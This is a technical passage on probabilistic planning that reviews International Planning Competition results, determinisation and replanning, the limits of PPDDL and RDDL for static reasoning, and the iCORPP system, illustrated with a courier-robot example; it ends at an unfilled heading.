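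A high score on this scale doesn't mean a plan is close to optimal. Aroosh and Taitler (2026), in *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration*, tested JaxPlan on HVAC, PowerGen and Reservoir (controlling water levels) and found that it improved quickly and then got stuck. They blame flat regions and sudden jumps in the smoothed reward. They add random noise to the actions during planning so that the planner also tries nearby plans that the gradient doesn't point to. In each round, the adaptive version simulates the current policy without noise, measures how strongly each step's action affects the total reward, and then adds the most noise at the steps with the strongest effect.

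The average total rewards, in thousands, were as follows. Higher is better, and each average covers 20 training runs.

| Problem | JaxPlan | Constant noise | Adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVAC, 10 zones | −2,987 | −1,556 | −1,371 |
| HVAC, 20 zones | −5,793 | −5,799 | −2,087 |
| PowerGen, 7 generators | −44.7 | −4.6 | 10.1 |
| PowerGen, 11 generators | −54.0 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| Reservoir, 15 reservoirs | −689 | −248 | −247 |
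| Reservoir, 30 reservoirs | −2,364 | −1,116 | −816 |

Some form of noise helped on every problem except the larger HVAC one, where only the adaptive version made progress. On the smaller Reservoir problem, constant noise did as well as the adaptive version. On the larger PowerGen problem, a lower constant level than the one in the table scored 16.3, and the difference from 16.9 is well within the spread between runs.

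These results are compatible with JaxPlan's high scores of 2024. Aroosh and Taitler trained one small neural network per run as a fixed policy, whereas Gimelfarb and colleagues let JaxPlan replan at every step. The 2026 tests included neither DiSProD nor a planner that replans, so they don't show how much of the gain would remain if the planner could replan.

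## What the planning competitions showed

The International Planning Competition began in 1998 with deterministic problems and added a probabilistic track, organised by Younes and colleagues, in 2004. A plan for a deterministic problem can be checked by carrying it out once. A policy for an uncertain world is harder to judge, because it may be too large to write down and its exact value depends on every possible course of events. The organisers therefore had the planners act in a simulated world and averaged the results.

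### The contest of 2004

Each planner received 20 unseen problems in PPDDL. For each problem, it connected to a server, which sent the initial state. The planner replied with an action, and the server drew an outcome at random and sent back the next state. This repeated until the planner reached the goal, gave up or ran out of time. The planner had 15 minutes per problem to plan and complete 30 runs, and an unfinished run scored zero. Some problems rewarded reaching the goal and penalized actions. In the others, only reaching the goal counted, and it was worth 500 points.

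Results from 30 runs still depend partly on luck. A planner that reaches the goal half the time succeeds in between 10 and 20 of the 30 runs in about 95% of such tests.

Seven groups entered ten planners. Some used methods from the MDP literature, such as a labelled version of RTDP and symbolic heuristic search. The overall winner, FF-Replan, hardly used the probabilities.

### FF-Replan and determinisation

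*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that determinises the problem, as PROST does for its initial estimates. The program passes the determinised problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, and follows the plan that FF returns. If an action has an unexpected outcome, the program calls FF again from the new state.

The version that won in 2004 used single-outcome determinisation, which keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The team later switched to all-outcomes determinisation, which turns every outcome into a separate action. The courier's "go" then becomes "go and deliver" and "go and stay at Midway", and FF can use either in its plan.

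Either version would send the courier by the short route, because in both determinised problems that single action can lead straight to Delivered. Ignoring the probabilities does no harm at Midway, though, because if "go" fails, the courier is still at Midway and FF-Replan plans "go" again.

All-outcomes determinisation can also produce a very large number of actions. The journey during which any of 20 shops may open would become about a million deterministic actions.

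Action costs can restore some of the information about probabilities. *An Experimental Comparison of Classical, FOND and Probabilistic Planning*, by Hertle, Dornhege and colleagues, sets the cost of an outcome with probability p to 1/p, which is the expected number of tries if a failure changes nothing. For the courier this gives 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the short route and 1 + 1/0.9 = 2.11 for the long one, so the planner still chooses the short route. The formula assumes that a lost robot can try again. A cost of −log p instead favours the plan whose actions are most likely to all have their intended outcomes. The short route then costs 0.22 and the long one 0.11, so the planner correctly prefers the long route, but it would accept any detour, however long, for a slightly higher probability of success.

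### Why it won, and where it did badly

Fourteen of the 20 problems were versions of Blocksworld, where the planner stacks blocks, and Boxworld, where it delivers boxes by truck and plane. In Blocksworld, a block slips onto the table with probability 0.25. In Boxworld, a truck ends up in the wrong city with probability 0.2. The planner can recover from both failures, just as the courier can recover from a failed "go". FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 runs on 12 of these 14 problems.

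The scoring weighted these problems heavily. The nine Blocksworld problems alone were worth up to 4,500 points, less small action costs, while perfect play on the six problems outside the two families would have earned about 1,450. In a separate ranking on those six, FF-Replan fell well behind. A symbolic search planner from the University of Massachusetts came first, though part of its score came from a server bug that let it take unavailable actions in Tireworld.

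The organisers had designed several of the six to defeat a planner that ignores chance, and they calculated how much worse it would do. In Tireworld, a car gets a flat tyre on each move with probability 0.15, and a flat without a spare ends the run. The shortest route has nine moves and no spares, so it succeeds with probability 0.85⁹, or 0.23. The best policy makes detours to collect spares and succeeds with probability 0.57.

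Towers of Hanoise is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with five disks that the planner may drop and lose permanently. Until the biggest disk has moved, moving one disk succeeds with probability 0.99 and moving two at once with probability 0.80. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90. Moving the four smaller disks takes 15 single moves or three double moves. Single moves are better before the biggest disk moves, with a success probability of 0.86 compared with 0.51 for double moves. Double moves are better after that because fewer are needed. Switching to double moves once the biggest disk has moved gives an overall success probability of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for single moves throughout and 0.37 for double moves wherever possible.

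In Exploding Blocksworld, each block has a 0.3 chance of detonating every time the planner puts it down, until it has detonated once. The detonation destroys whatever is underneath. The usual method for Blocksworld begins by unstacking everything onto the table. After it puts down seven blocks, the table has been destroyed with probability 1 − 0.7⁷ = 0.92. A careful planner first detonates the blocks by putting them down on others that it doesn't need. On the competition problem, it could succeed with probability 0.49.

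Yoon and colleagues list the number of successes in 30 runs. They also tested their all-outcomes version, which had not competed. The table compares both versions with the best policy's expected number of successes, leaving out the Tireworld result affected by the bug.

| Problem | Best policy | FF-Replan in 2004 | All-outcomes version | Best other entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld (goal only) | 17 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
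| Towers of Hanoise | 19 | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 15 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Fileworld | 30 | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Zeno Travel | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The seven successes in Tireworld match what the shortest route should give. But the score of zero on the Towers is worse than either careless plan would produce, so ignoring the dropped disks doesn't fully explain it. In Zeno Travel, steps such as boarding succeed only once in 20 or 30 tries, to imitate actions that take time. The most likely outcome of each try is that nothing happens, so the 2004 version planned as if nobody could ever board the plane. In Exploding Blocksworld, every planner that used probabilities failed in all its runs, so using them did not guarantee success.

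The organisers concluded that adding random failures to a deterministic problem does not make it an interesting probabilistic one.

### Problems where the probabilities matter

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, proposed criteria for telling such problems apart. They call a problem probabilistically interesting if it meets three conditions:

- There is more than one way to reach the goal.
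- Some action has at least two outcomes from which the planner can still reach the goal.
- Some action lowers the best achievable chance of success and rules out an alternative on another way to the goal.

The courier problem qualifies. The robot can deliver by either route, and "go" leaves delivery possible whether or not it succeeds. Taking the short route lowers the best chance of delivery from 1 to 0.8 and rules out the long route. Ordinary Blocksworld fails the last condition because every mistake there can be undone. A problem whose only risk is unavoidable isn't interesting either. If the short route were the only one, a planner that accounted for the risk would act exactly as FF-Replan does.

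Little and Thiebaux also introduced Triangle Tireworld, in which the roads form a triangle. The direct route to the goal follows one side, and the only route with a spare tyre at every stop is the longest detour, along the other two. Hertle and colleagues tested planners on 15 versions of increasing size, with a flat-tyre probability of 0.2. A replanner built on the classical planner Fast Downward got stuck in 15 of 100 runs on the smallest version, 62 on the third and 99 on the largest, under both kinds of determinisation. PROST, the UCT-based planner, got stuck in at most 20 on any version. The planner MyND, which ignores probabilities and looks for strategies that always keep the goal reachable, never got stuck, but it found a strategy within 30 minutes only for the seven smallest versions.

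### The remaining PPDDL contests

Bonet and Givan (2005) planned different criteria for probabilistic planning, non-deterministic planning (which has no probabilities) and planning without observations in *5th International Planning Competition*, their call for entries to the 2006 contest. The probabilistic contest had nine domains with 15 problems each. The official winner was FPG, which adjusts the parameters of a policy by following the gradient of its performance. FF-Replan, which Givan helped develop, did not compete, but Yoon and colleagues later ran its all-outcomes version on the same problems. It reached the goal more often than FPG in eight of the nine domains, and its average success rate over the domains was 77%, compared with 54% for FPG.

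Much of the result was again due to the choice of problems. Yoon and colleagues found that many of the 2006 Tireworld problems needed no careful choice of route, and that the exploding blocks mattered much less than in 2004. They suggested that organisers run a replanner on draft problems and discard those it solves easily. Success rates also don't show how many actions a planner used. In Blocksworld, the planner FOALP solved every run with about 37 actions on average, while FF-Replan solved 86% of runs and averaged 73 actions. But FOALP solved nothing in five of the nine domains.

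Yoon and colleagues also proposed ways to make replanning take more account of risk. Policy rollout simulates each available action many times, following FF-Replan after the action, and compares the average results. In the courier example, the short route averages 20 and the long one 34.5, so the robot takes the long route. A prototype did significantly better than FF-Replan on the 2006 version of Exploding Blocksworld.

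Their other proposal, hindsight optimisation, samples all the chance outcomes in advance, finds a plan for that future, and repeats. In the version they sketch, the planner then takes the most common first action among these plans. This version would still wrongly send the courier by the short route, because that route works in 80% of the futures and is the shortest plan in each of those.

The 2008 contest, the last to use PPDDL, included Triangle Tireworld. The winning planner, RFF, by Florent Teichteil-Königsbuch, Ugur Kuter and Guillaume Infantes, still relied on FF but did more planning before it acted. It simulated its current plan, found the states it was most likely to reach that the plan didn't cover, and called FF from those as well. It repeated this until the chance of reaching an uncovered state was small.

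### RDDL and the rise of PROST

The move to RDDL in 2011 changed which problems the organisers could set. Goals gave way to rewards collected over 40 steps, and domains such as traffic and lift control had many independent events at each step. According to ICAPS, there were eight domains with ten problems each. On each problem, a planner's score was

max(0, (its average reward − baseline) / (best competitor's average reward − baseline)),

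where the baseline was the better of acting at random and doing nothing. A planner had 24 hours for all 80 problems. With 30 runs of 40 steps on each, that is 0.9 seconds per decision.

PROST won on the fully observable problems, and Glutton, an earlier planner from the developers of GOURMAND, came second. On the partially observable problems, which PPDDL cannot express, POMDPX from the National University of Singapore won and a team from KAIST in South Korea came second.

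RDDL also made replanning harder. In the wildfire domain, which the organisers added in 2014, an ordinary cell with four burning neighbours catches fire with probability 0.38. Because this is less than a half, fire in a most-likely determinisation doesn't spread to a cell until five of its neighbours are burning. All-outcomes determinisation would need a separate action for every combination of cells that might ignite. PROST's initial estimates have the same weakness as most-likely determinisation, but its simulations can correct them.

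The 2014 contest kept the format and the one-second pace. It combined four domains from 2011 with four others, including Triangle Tireworld. Sanner, Grzes and Hoey (2014), in *IPPC Discrete Track Results*, give these average scores for the fully observable track, where 1 would mean the best result on every problem:

| Planner | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PROST 2014 | Extension of UCT | 0.825 ± 0.067 |
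| PROST 2011 | Extension of UCT | 0.769 ± 0.072 |
| G-Pack (official second place) | Variant of labelled RTDP | 0.734 ± 0.080 |
| PPUDD, better version | Variant of SPUDD | 0.373 ± 0.082 |
| LRTDP | Labelled RTDP with decision diagrams | 0.198 ± 0.061 |

The ranges for the top three overlap, so their order is less certain than their lead over the rest. Two planners that used variants of RTDP scored 0.734 and 0.198, which suggests that the implementation mattered as much as the algorithm. The partially observable track had only two entrants. The Singapore team won again, with a mixture of POMCP and a sparse search over beliefs, and scored 0.776 to KAIST's 0.329. Across both tracks, the number of competitors had fallen from 11 to 6.

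PROST's success depended partly on problems whose rewards come soon. Hertle and colleagues tested the 2014 configuration on a robot that tidies a house, where it has to take many actions before the reward improves. From the fifth of ten problems onwards, PROST did nothing useful. The replanner with most-likely determinisation completed the task without reaching any dead ends. Grasping an object without first looking where things are succeeds with probability 0.3, so this determinisation treats the grasp as certain to fail, and the replanner has the robot look first. With all-outcomes determinisation, the same replanner planned as if the grasp would work, and on one problem it got stuck in 88 of 100 runs.

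### A disputed ranking in 2018

The 2018 contest had eight domains with 20 problems each, 75 runs per problem and horizons of up to 120 steps. It also closed a loophole by requiring planners to announce before each run whether it counted. In 2011, a planner could make more than 30 runs and only the last 30 counted, so it could stop after a lucky streak. Suppose the courier always took the short route. About one in a hundred blocks of 30 runs would contain at least 29 deliveries and average 45 or more, while the long route, the better policy, earns 40. A planner with time for several thousand runs could usually stop on such a streak.

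PROST-DD, which adds decision diagrams to PROST's initial estimates, was the official winner of the probabilistic track at IPC 2018. Geißer and Speck, who wrote PROST-DD, and Keller evaluated the planners again in *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018*, after the planners' developers had fixed bugs. The maximum score is 160.

| Planner | Official score | With updated versions |
|---|---|---|
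| PROST-DD, better version | 68.8 | 81.6 |
| Random Bandit | 65.6 | 62.5 |
| SOGBOFA | 62.3 | 91.0 |
| PROST 2014 (not competing) | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| PROST 2011 (not competing) | 67.9 | 62.9 |

The old PROST had beaten every competitor, and after the repairs SOGBOFA was well ahead. SOGBOFA writes the value of an action as a formula and improves the action by following the formula's gradient, much as JaxPlan does. It doesn't have to list every grounded action, which gave it an advantage in domains such as Red-finned Blue-eye, where some problems have over a million actions. It did very badly in Push Your Luck, a small dice game about when to stop rolling, where the versions of PROST that use UCT\* often matched the best possible reward. Two planners that trained neural networks before acting scored below 30, even though the organisers had raised the time limits to between one and six hours per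 problem partly to help such planners.

The scoring can produce the wrong winner. Geißer and colleagues give an example with two problems and a baseline of 0, where planner A earns 5 and 1 and planner B earns 1 and 2. Scored against the best competitor on each problem, A gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points and B gets 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so A wins. But if the best possible rewards are 100 and 2, both planners did terribly on the first problem and B solved the second perfectly. Scored against those rewards, A gets 0.55 and B gets 1.01. Adding a third planner that does well on the first problem could also reverse the order of A and B. Scoring against the optimal rewards would fix this, but they are too hard to compute for most of the problems. Ranking planners on each problem avoids comparing the sizes of rewards, but it has the same difficulties as voting systems.

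### Continuous problems in 2023

The 2023 contest moved almost entirely to problems with continuous quantities, such as heating buildings and steering drones, and its organisers aimed to attract reinforcement learning researchers. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports that a record 29 competitors registered. Four passed the trial run, three of them with learning methods that don't use the model. The organisers could evaluate only one final submission, the planner DiSProD.

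DiSProD, which uses gradients and passes probability distributions from one step to the next, therefore won unopposed. The organisers compared it with two versions of JaxPlan, one that optimises a fixed sequence of actions and one that trains a neural network as a policy. Over eight domains with five problems each, DiSProD did best on 18 problems, the fixed sequences on 15 and the network on 10, with ties counted for each tied method. DiSProD did best on all five drone problems, and the fixed sequences did best on all five car-racing problems. The contest doesn't show whether learning methods would have done worse, since none of them finished. The organisers think that these methods struggle most with large state and action spaces, which take too long to explore, and that they can't exploit the structure in an RDDL file.

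Competitors also had a week to tune their planners on three of the five problems in each domain, so the contest tested adaptation as well as general planning ability. In discussing the classical track, Taitler and colleagues warn that no set of competition domains represents all possible tasks.

The International Planning Competition scheduled numeric tracks for May and June 2026, with problems that involve quantities but not chance. The conference in Dublin also had the first International Epistemic Planning Competition, for planning that involves what agents know. There seems to have been no probabilistic track, which would make the 2023 contest the latest in the series. The Beluga challenge has since had a probabilistic track, but all its problems come from one logistics task.

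## What the models and languages cannot answer about an unchanging world

In the competitions, each planner received a model and a starting state and had to choose actions. Other questions about the world involve no action, such as whether the glass corridor can be sunlit while its blinds are closed, or how likely it is to be sunlit now if the sky is clear. Zhang and Stone (2020), in *iCORPP*, argue that MDPs, POMDPs, PPDDL and RDDL represent knowledge about actions well but are not designed for questions about stationary worlds. As a result, they write, one can't use an MDP or a POMDP to ask whether a state is valid, or to estimate the state of the world before taking any action.

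A stationary world is a world considered at one moment, without actions or change. A world with stationary dynamics can still change, as the courier's does when the robot moves. *A Survey of Knowledge-based Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Zhang and Sridharan, 2020) similarly distinguishes methods that draw conclusions from a snapshot of the world from methods that reason about changes over a series of steps, as planning and fault diagnosis do.

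### Where the courier's prior comes from

Before the courier looked, it assigned probability 1/3 to the corridor being sunlit, and that number came from outside the model. Suppose the building's manager can explain the number. The corridor is sunlit if and only if it is morning, the sky is clear and the blinds are open. The sky is clear with probability 0.5 and the blinds are open with probability 2/3, independently. The robot's clock shows that it is morning, so the probability that the corridor is sunlit is 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3.

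These are static rules. They relate facts at a single moment and mention no action. Any further fact changes the answer, and often the best plan too:

| What the robot learns | Chance of sunlight | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1/3 | Look first | 36.2 |
| The sky is clear | 2/3 | Long route | 34.5 |
| The blinds are open | 1/2 | Long route | 34.5 |
| The sky is cloudy | 0 | Short route | 50 |
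| It is afternoon | 0 | Short route | 50 |

The rules also support inference from effects to causes. If the corridor is dark in the morning, the chance that the sky is clear falls from 1/2 to 1/4, because the sky could then be clear only if the blinds were closed.

A weather report helps the courier robot more than looking does. The robot earns 34.5 when the sky is clear and 50 when it is cloudy, and each happens half the time, so it averages 42.3. A robot that keeps the prior of 1/3 in the afternoon wastes a step on looking and averages 42.6 instead of 50.

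The modeller has to do this reasoning outside the POMDP and enter the resulting 2/3 as the initial belief. The belief update computes each belief from the previous one, so it can't produce the first. It also can't use a weather report that comes before the first action, because observations arrive only after an action. The courier's model also has no variable for the sky.

### Turning the prior into a step

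But Zhang and Stone's conclusion is too strong, because a modeller can encode any prior as a transition. The modeller adds a dummy state whose only action, "wait", leads to each real state with its prior probability. A fact that the robot learns beforehand becomes an observation received after the wait. Updating the belief by Bayes' rule is then the same calculation as in the table, provided that the state includes the sky and the blinds.

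The set-up step in the RDDL courier file was an example of this, but it drew the light directly with probability 1/3. The file can contain the manager's rules instead:

```
sky-clear'   = if (ready) then sky-clear
               else Bernoulli(0.5);
blinds-open' = if (ready) then blinds-open
               else Bernoulli(2.0 / 3.0);
sunlit'      = MORNING ^ sky-clear' ^ blinds-open';
see-sky      = sky-clear';
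```

`MORNING` is a non-fluent, and if it is false, `sunlit'` is false too. A planner that tracks beliefs gets the weather from the observation `see-sky` and computes a belief of 2/3 or 0 without help from the modeller.

The modeller has to foresee every kind of report, though. If a colleague might phone about the blinds, the file needs another observation, with a third value for "no call". If each of 20 facts may be reported as true, reported as false or not mentioned, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible combinations of reports. In a language built for reasoning, the modeller can add any of them as evidence without changing the rules.

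### What PPDDL and RDDL can check

PPDDL's random initial states work the same way. Younes and colleagues suggest treating the initial conditions as the effects of an action that must happen just before time 0. A PPDDL file can specify separate random draws for the sky and the blinds, but it has no rule for deriving `sunlit` from them. The modeller must either list the four combinations of sky and blinds and mark one as sunlit, or repeat the three conditions wherever an action depends on the light. The planner then sees the state that the server drew, so it has nothing left to estimate.

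PPDDL also does not distinguish valid states from invalid ones. By definition, its state space contains every assignment of values to the variables, including the one in which the courier's parcel is delivered and the robot is lost. In the dynamic Bayesian network of a PPDDL action, no arrow connects two variables at the present time, as a static rule would.

Reachability is a poor substitute for validity because a valid state may be unreachable. A planner can determine whether any sequence of actions leads to a given state, but a courier that began at Midway could never reach Start, which is a valid state. A better workaround is an action `check` with the static rule as its precondition and `(valid)` as its effect. With `(valid)` as the goal, the planner finds a one-step plan if the initial state satisfies the rule and no plan otherwise.

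PDDL, the parent language, has a similar gap. The Blocksworld domain file does not forbid an initial state in which block A rests on block B and B rests on A. Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2024) point out in *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains* that modellers convey such restrictions in plain language or leave them to unspoken convention. Haslum and Correa (2024) show how loose the format is by defining one "universal" domain that has every planning problem as an instance.

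Grundke and colleagues propose specifying the acceptable initial states with axioms, the rules that define PDDL's derived predicates. The modeller writes axioms for a predicate `legal`, and an initial state is acceptable if `legal` follows from it. For a fixed domain, this test takes polynomial time. If the axioms may use an arbitrary ordering of the objects, they can express every property of an initial state that a program can test in polynomial time.

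*Verifinsta* (Grundke, Röger and Helmert, 2026) uses an ordinary planner to check whether a problem is legal. It deletes all the actions and makes `legal` the goal, so the planner either returns an empty plan, which means the problem is legal, or fails. On 1,688 problems from the learning track of the 2023 competition, with five minutes and 4 GiB of memory for each, it found 1,560 legal and 13 illegal, and ran out of time or memory on the other 115. One of the illegal problems marked a floor tile as clear although a robot was standing on it. The rules needed checking too. In one domain the tool at first rejected 127 of 188 problems, mostly because the axioms didn't match the program that had generated the problems. Planners can therefore be used to answer some static questions if the language has axioms. PPDDL1.0 has none, and the method doesn't deal with probabilities.

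RDDL comes closer with its state invariants. The modeller could write `sunlit => (sky-clear ^ blinds-open)`, and pyRDDLGym would test this in the initial state and after every step. This test answers Zhang and Stone's question about validity for one complete state at a time, but it doesn't show whether a partial description can be completed. The instance file can't leave a variable's value unknown, because any variable it omits takes its default value. To find out whether some facts can be true together when 20 others are unknown, a user might have to test a million states. Invariants stop the simulation when the formulas produce a state the modeller had ruled out, but they don't derive any facts.

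The courier's questions therefore have different answers:

| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is sunlight under a clear sky, if the state has no variable for the sky? | Impossible | The model contains nothing to condition on |
| Is this complete state valid? | Supported in RDDL, not in PPDDL | PPDDL needs a workaround such as `check` |
| Can these few facts be true together? | Unsupported | Someone has to search through the missing facts |
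| How likely is sunlight under a clear sky, if the state includes the sky? | Possible at a price | It takes a set-up step, extra observations and a larger state |
| What should the robot assume about the blinds, if nobody has a probability for them? | Impossible | A belief needs a number |

### The price in states

Zhang and Stone estimate the price for a robot that moves between 30 positions, with five kinds of weather, three times of day and people who may get in the way. If the state records two yes-or-no facts about each position and whether the episode has ended, the number of states is

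30 × 2⁶⁰ × 5 × 3 × 2,

which is more than 2⁶⁹, or about 10²¹. The planner in their own system needs only the position and the end-of-episode flag, which makes 60 states.

Most of the larger number comes from leaving out the static rules. Zhang and Stone don't name the two facts, but their navigation rules use sunlight and obstruction. If these are the two, the weather and the time of day determine the sunlight at every position, so a factor of 2³⁰ drops out and about 10¹² states remain. If there is only one walker, as in their experiments, the walker's 30 possible positions replace the other factor of 2³⁰, leaving 27,000 states, which value iteration can handle easily. Zhang and Stone do call their enumeration naive, and sampling planners such as POMCP have handled 10⁵⁶ states. The small model requires the weather, the time and the walker to stay fixed while the robot acts, and it has to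 be rebuilt when they change.

*Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process* (Wang and Lee, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to move three blocks from one room to another and may stack them first. The description uses 24 two-valued variables: three for the blocks' rooms, three for whether the top of each block is clear, nine for which block is directly on which, and nine for which is anywhere above which. These variables have 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, combinations, but only 44 are physically possible. Three blocks in one room can stand in 13 ways: all separate, a pair and a single block (six ways), or a tower (six ways). With two blocks in that room and one in the other, there are nine ways. Exchanging the rooms doubles the total from 22 to 44. With five blocks, there are 2,512 valid states among 2⁶⁰ combinations.

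A search that starts from a valid state and uses correct actions never reaches an invalid state. Invalid states matter to planners that list all states in a table, and to a robot that isn't sure where the blocks are and must spread its initial belief over the possibilities.

### Rules that refer to themselves

The blocks example also shows what PPDDL loses without static rules. When the robot moves the bottom block of a tower, the blocks above it move too. Wang and Lee express this with two rules. Block A is above block B if A is directly on B, or if A is above some block that is above B. If A is above B, then A is in the same room as B. The first rule recursively defines the transitive closure of "directly on". The second makes the movement of the upper blocks an indirect effect, so the action "move" needs to mention only the block the robot pushes.

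In PPDDL, every action has to update derived facts itself, such as which places can be reached from which, and this can be difficult. Suppose streets join places A and B, B and C, and A and C. If street A–B closes, B is still reachable from A through C. In a town without street A–C, the same closure cuts B off from A. The reachability facts before the closure are identical in the two towns, so the action can't work out the new facts from the old ones and has to search the street map. Axioms can do this, and Grundke and Röger (2025) prove that they express exactly the queries of least fixed point logic, which is first-order logic with recursive definitions. In general, a translator can't remove axioms without making either the domain description or the plans grow faster than any polynomial.

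RDDL can represent some indirect effects, so Wang and Lee's other claim, that such effects are hard to represent in RDDL, is too broad. In the courier file above, an action that closes the blinds would darken the corridor through the formula for `sunlit'`, without mentioning the light. Recursive effects are difficult. In a tower of blocks, each block's next room would depend on the next room of the block beneath it, so the formula would refer to itself. RDDL forbids that, even though no real tower contains a loop.

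Some real dependencies are cyclic, and Bueno, Mauá and colleagues note in *Markov Decision Processes Specified by Probabilistic Logic Programming* that neither PPDDL nor RDDL can model such cycles in a straightforward way. Their example is people who buy a product because someone they trust has bought it. Suppose Ann and Bob trust each other, and each buys independently with probability 0.2 and copies the other's purchase with probability 0.3. Ann then buys with probability 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.248. A logic program can express this with one rule for independent purchases and one for copied ones, and its semantics exclude the case in which each buys only because the other did.

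### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

People often rely on defaults, which are rules that hold unless there is evidence against them. Zhang and Stone's robot assumes by default that an area near a window is under sunlight in the mornings. They write this rule in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a fact can be true, false or unknown. If the robot learns that the area is dark, it drops the conclusion but keeps the rule unchanged.

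RDDL's `default = false` only fills in a value that the file leaves out, and PPDDL likewise treats any unlisted fact as false. Neither language distinguishes a fact that is false from one that nobody has checked. A POMDP can imitate a default assumption with a high prior probability, which later observations can lower. But somebody has to supply that probability, and Zhang and Sridharan doubt that this is always natural, as with "books are usually in the library but cookbooks are in the kitchen".

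A default assumption is a poor substitute for a known probability. If the courier assumed that the blinds were open, it would put the chance of sunlight at 1/2 and take the long route, which yields 34.5. With the correct probability of 2/3 that the blinds are open, it would look first and average 36.2.

### What reasoning languages cannot plan

Languages that combine logic and probability have the opposite weakness. P-log, the one Zhang and Stone use, extends answer set programming. It generates every possible world consistent with its rules and gives each a probability. It could calculate all the chances of sunlight in the first table, but not the column of best plans, which depends on the rewards.

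Zhang and Stone review several such languages and find that most describe a static world. Some can also search for the actions most likely to reach a goal, which is a different objective from maximizing total reward. After a "clear" report, the courier's short route delivers the parcel with probability 0.97 and is worth 45.3. The long route always delivers eventually but is worth 34.5, so a planner that maximized the chance of delivery would choose the less valuable route. A program that only reasons also cannot decide to gather information. In Zhang and Stone's test with spoken delivery requests, a robot that relied on its stored knowledge and asked no questions identified only 19% of the requests correctly.

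A logic program can represent time by keeping a copy of every variable for each step. Wang and Lee's language, pBC+, adds rewards to such a program, but their theory covers a fixed number of steps, while the courier may need any number of tries at Midway. Bueno and colleagues' language, MDP-ProbLog, is an exception. It adds actions and rewards to the logic language ProbLog and uses value iteration to solve discounted problems without a time limit. Its rules may be short and recursive, but the solver still visits every state in each sweep, so it handles many variables no better than ordinary value iteration does.

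## Joining a knowledge base to a planner

The courier's POMDP can't infer the probability of sunlight from the weather. A P-log program can, but it can't choose the route with the highest expected reward. Some researchers combine the two abilities by writing static rules, actions and rewards in a single language. Others keep a reasoner and a planner as separate programs and pass results from one to the other.

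According to Zhang and Sridharan, linked programs need far less computation than reasoning in a single language, but they lose some expressive power, some guarantees of correctness, or both. For example, some linked systems save time by passing on a probable statement as if it were certain. If the courier made this mistake with "clear", it would take the short route, which is worth only 20.

### How iCORPP works

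iCORPP (interleaved commonsense reasoning and probabilistic planning), the system of Zhang and Stone, links P-log to an ordinary MDP or POMDP solver. It divides the variables into two groups. Endogenous variables are those the robot needs to change or find out, such as its position. Exogenous variables, such as the weather and the time of day, are those it only reads and adapts to. The reasoner covers both groups, but the planner covers only the endogenous variables that matter for the current task.

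1. *Facts.* The robot reads the value of each exogenous variable and falls back on a default where it can't.
2. *States.* P-log generates every world that is consistent with the facts and the rules. Each remaining combination of the relevant endogenous variables becomes a state.
3. *Prior.* If the robot can't observe some endogenous variable, P-log computes a probability for each state, and these probabilities become the initial belief of a POMDP.
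4. *Dynamics.* For every state, action and next state, P-log computes the transition probability under the present facts.
5. *Policy.* A solver computes the policy, using value iteration or tree search for an MDP and SARSOP for a POMDP.
6. *Action.* The robot follows the policy and keeps reading the exogenous variables. If new facts contradict the possible states, it goes back to step 2.

An earlier version, CORPP (2015), reasoned about states but not dynamics. If rain made the last stretch from Midway slippery, so that "go" succeeded 50% of the time instead of 90%, iCORPP could compute the new probability from a rule about rain, while CORPP would still plan with 90%.

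The building manager's rules for the glass corridor could look like this in P-log:

```
random(sky).      pr(sky = clear) = 1/2.
random(blinds).   pr(blinds = open) = 2/3.

sunlit  :- time = morning, sky = clear, blinds = open.
-sunlit :- not sunlit.
```

A `random` line declares a chance variable, and the `pr` line beside it gives a probability. The symbol `:-` means "if". `-sunlit` means that the corridor is not sunlit, whereas `not sunlit` means only that nothing establishes that it is. The last line therefore treats the corridor as dark unless the other rule applies. If it is morning, P-log generates four worlds:

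| Sky | Blinds | Corridor | Probability | Probability if the sky is clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Open | Sunlit | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Clear | Closed | Dark | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Cloudy | Open | Dark | 1/3 | 0 |
| Cloudy | Closed | Dark | 1/6 | 0 |

A weather report removes two of the worlds, and P-log rescales the probabilities of the other two. The planner receives only the resulting chance of sunlight, and its POMDP has the same five states as before: "Start, sunlit", "Start, clear", Midway, Delivered and Lost. The solver chooses the long route under a clear sky and the short route under a cloudy one. This gives the average of 42.3 from the previous section, compared with 36.2 for a robot that has to look first.

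That gain comes from the weather report, not from dividing the work between the knowledge base and the planner. A planner using the RDDL file with a sky observation could earn the same 42.3. The division keeps the planner's model small and lets the modeller add a rule about fog or cleaning hours without changing that model.

The gain also depends on the report being right, and iCORPP assumes that the robot observes exogenous variables without error. If the report were always wrong, the robot would take the short route under a clear sky, for −10 on average, and the long route under a cloudy one, for 34.5. Its overall average would be 12.3. Unless the report is right at least 80% of the time, a robot that trusts it completely does no better than one that looks. The modeller could avoid the problem by treating the report as a noisy signal and giving its accuracy in another `pr` line.

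A restart can also lose information. Suppose the courier looks, gets the report "clear", and then hears from a colleague that the blinds are open. Together, the look and the news give a 10% chance of sunlight, so the short route is worth 41. But iCORPP's algorithm computes each new prior from the rules and the outside facts alone. If the news triggered a restart, the chance would go back to 1/2 and the courier would take the long route, worth 34.5. To keep the result of the look, someone has to pass it to P-log as evidence.

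### The navigation test

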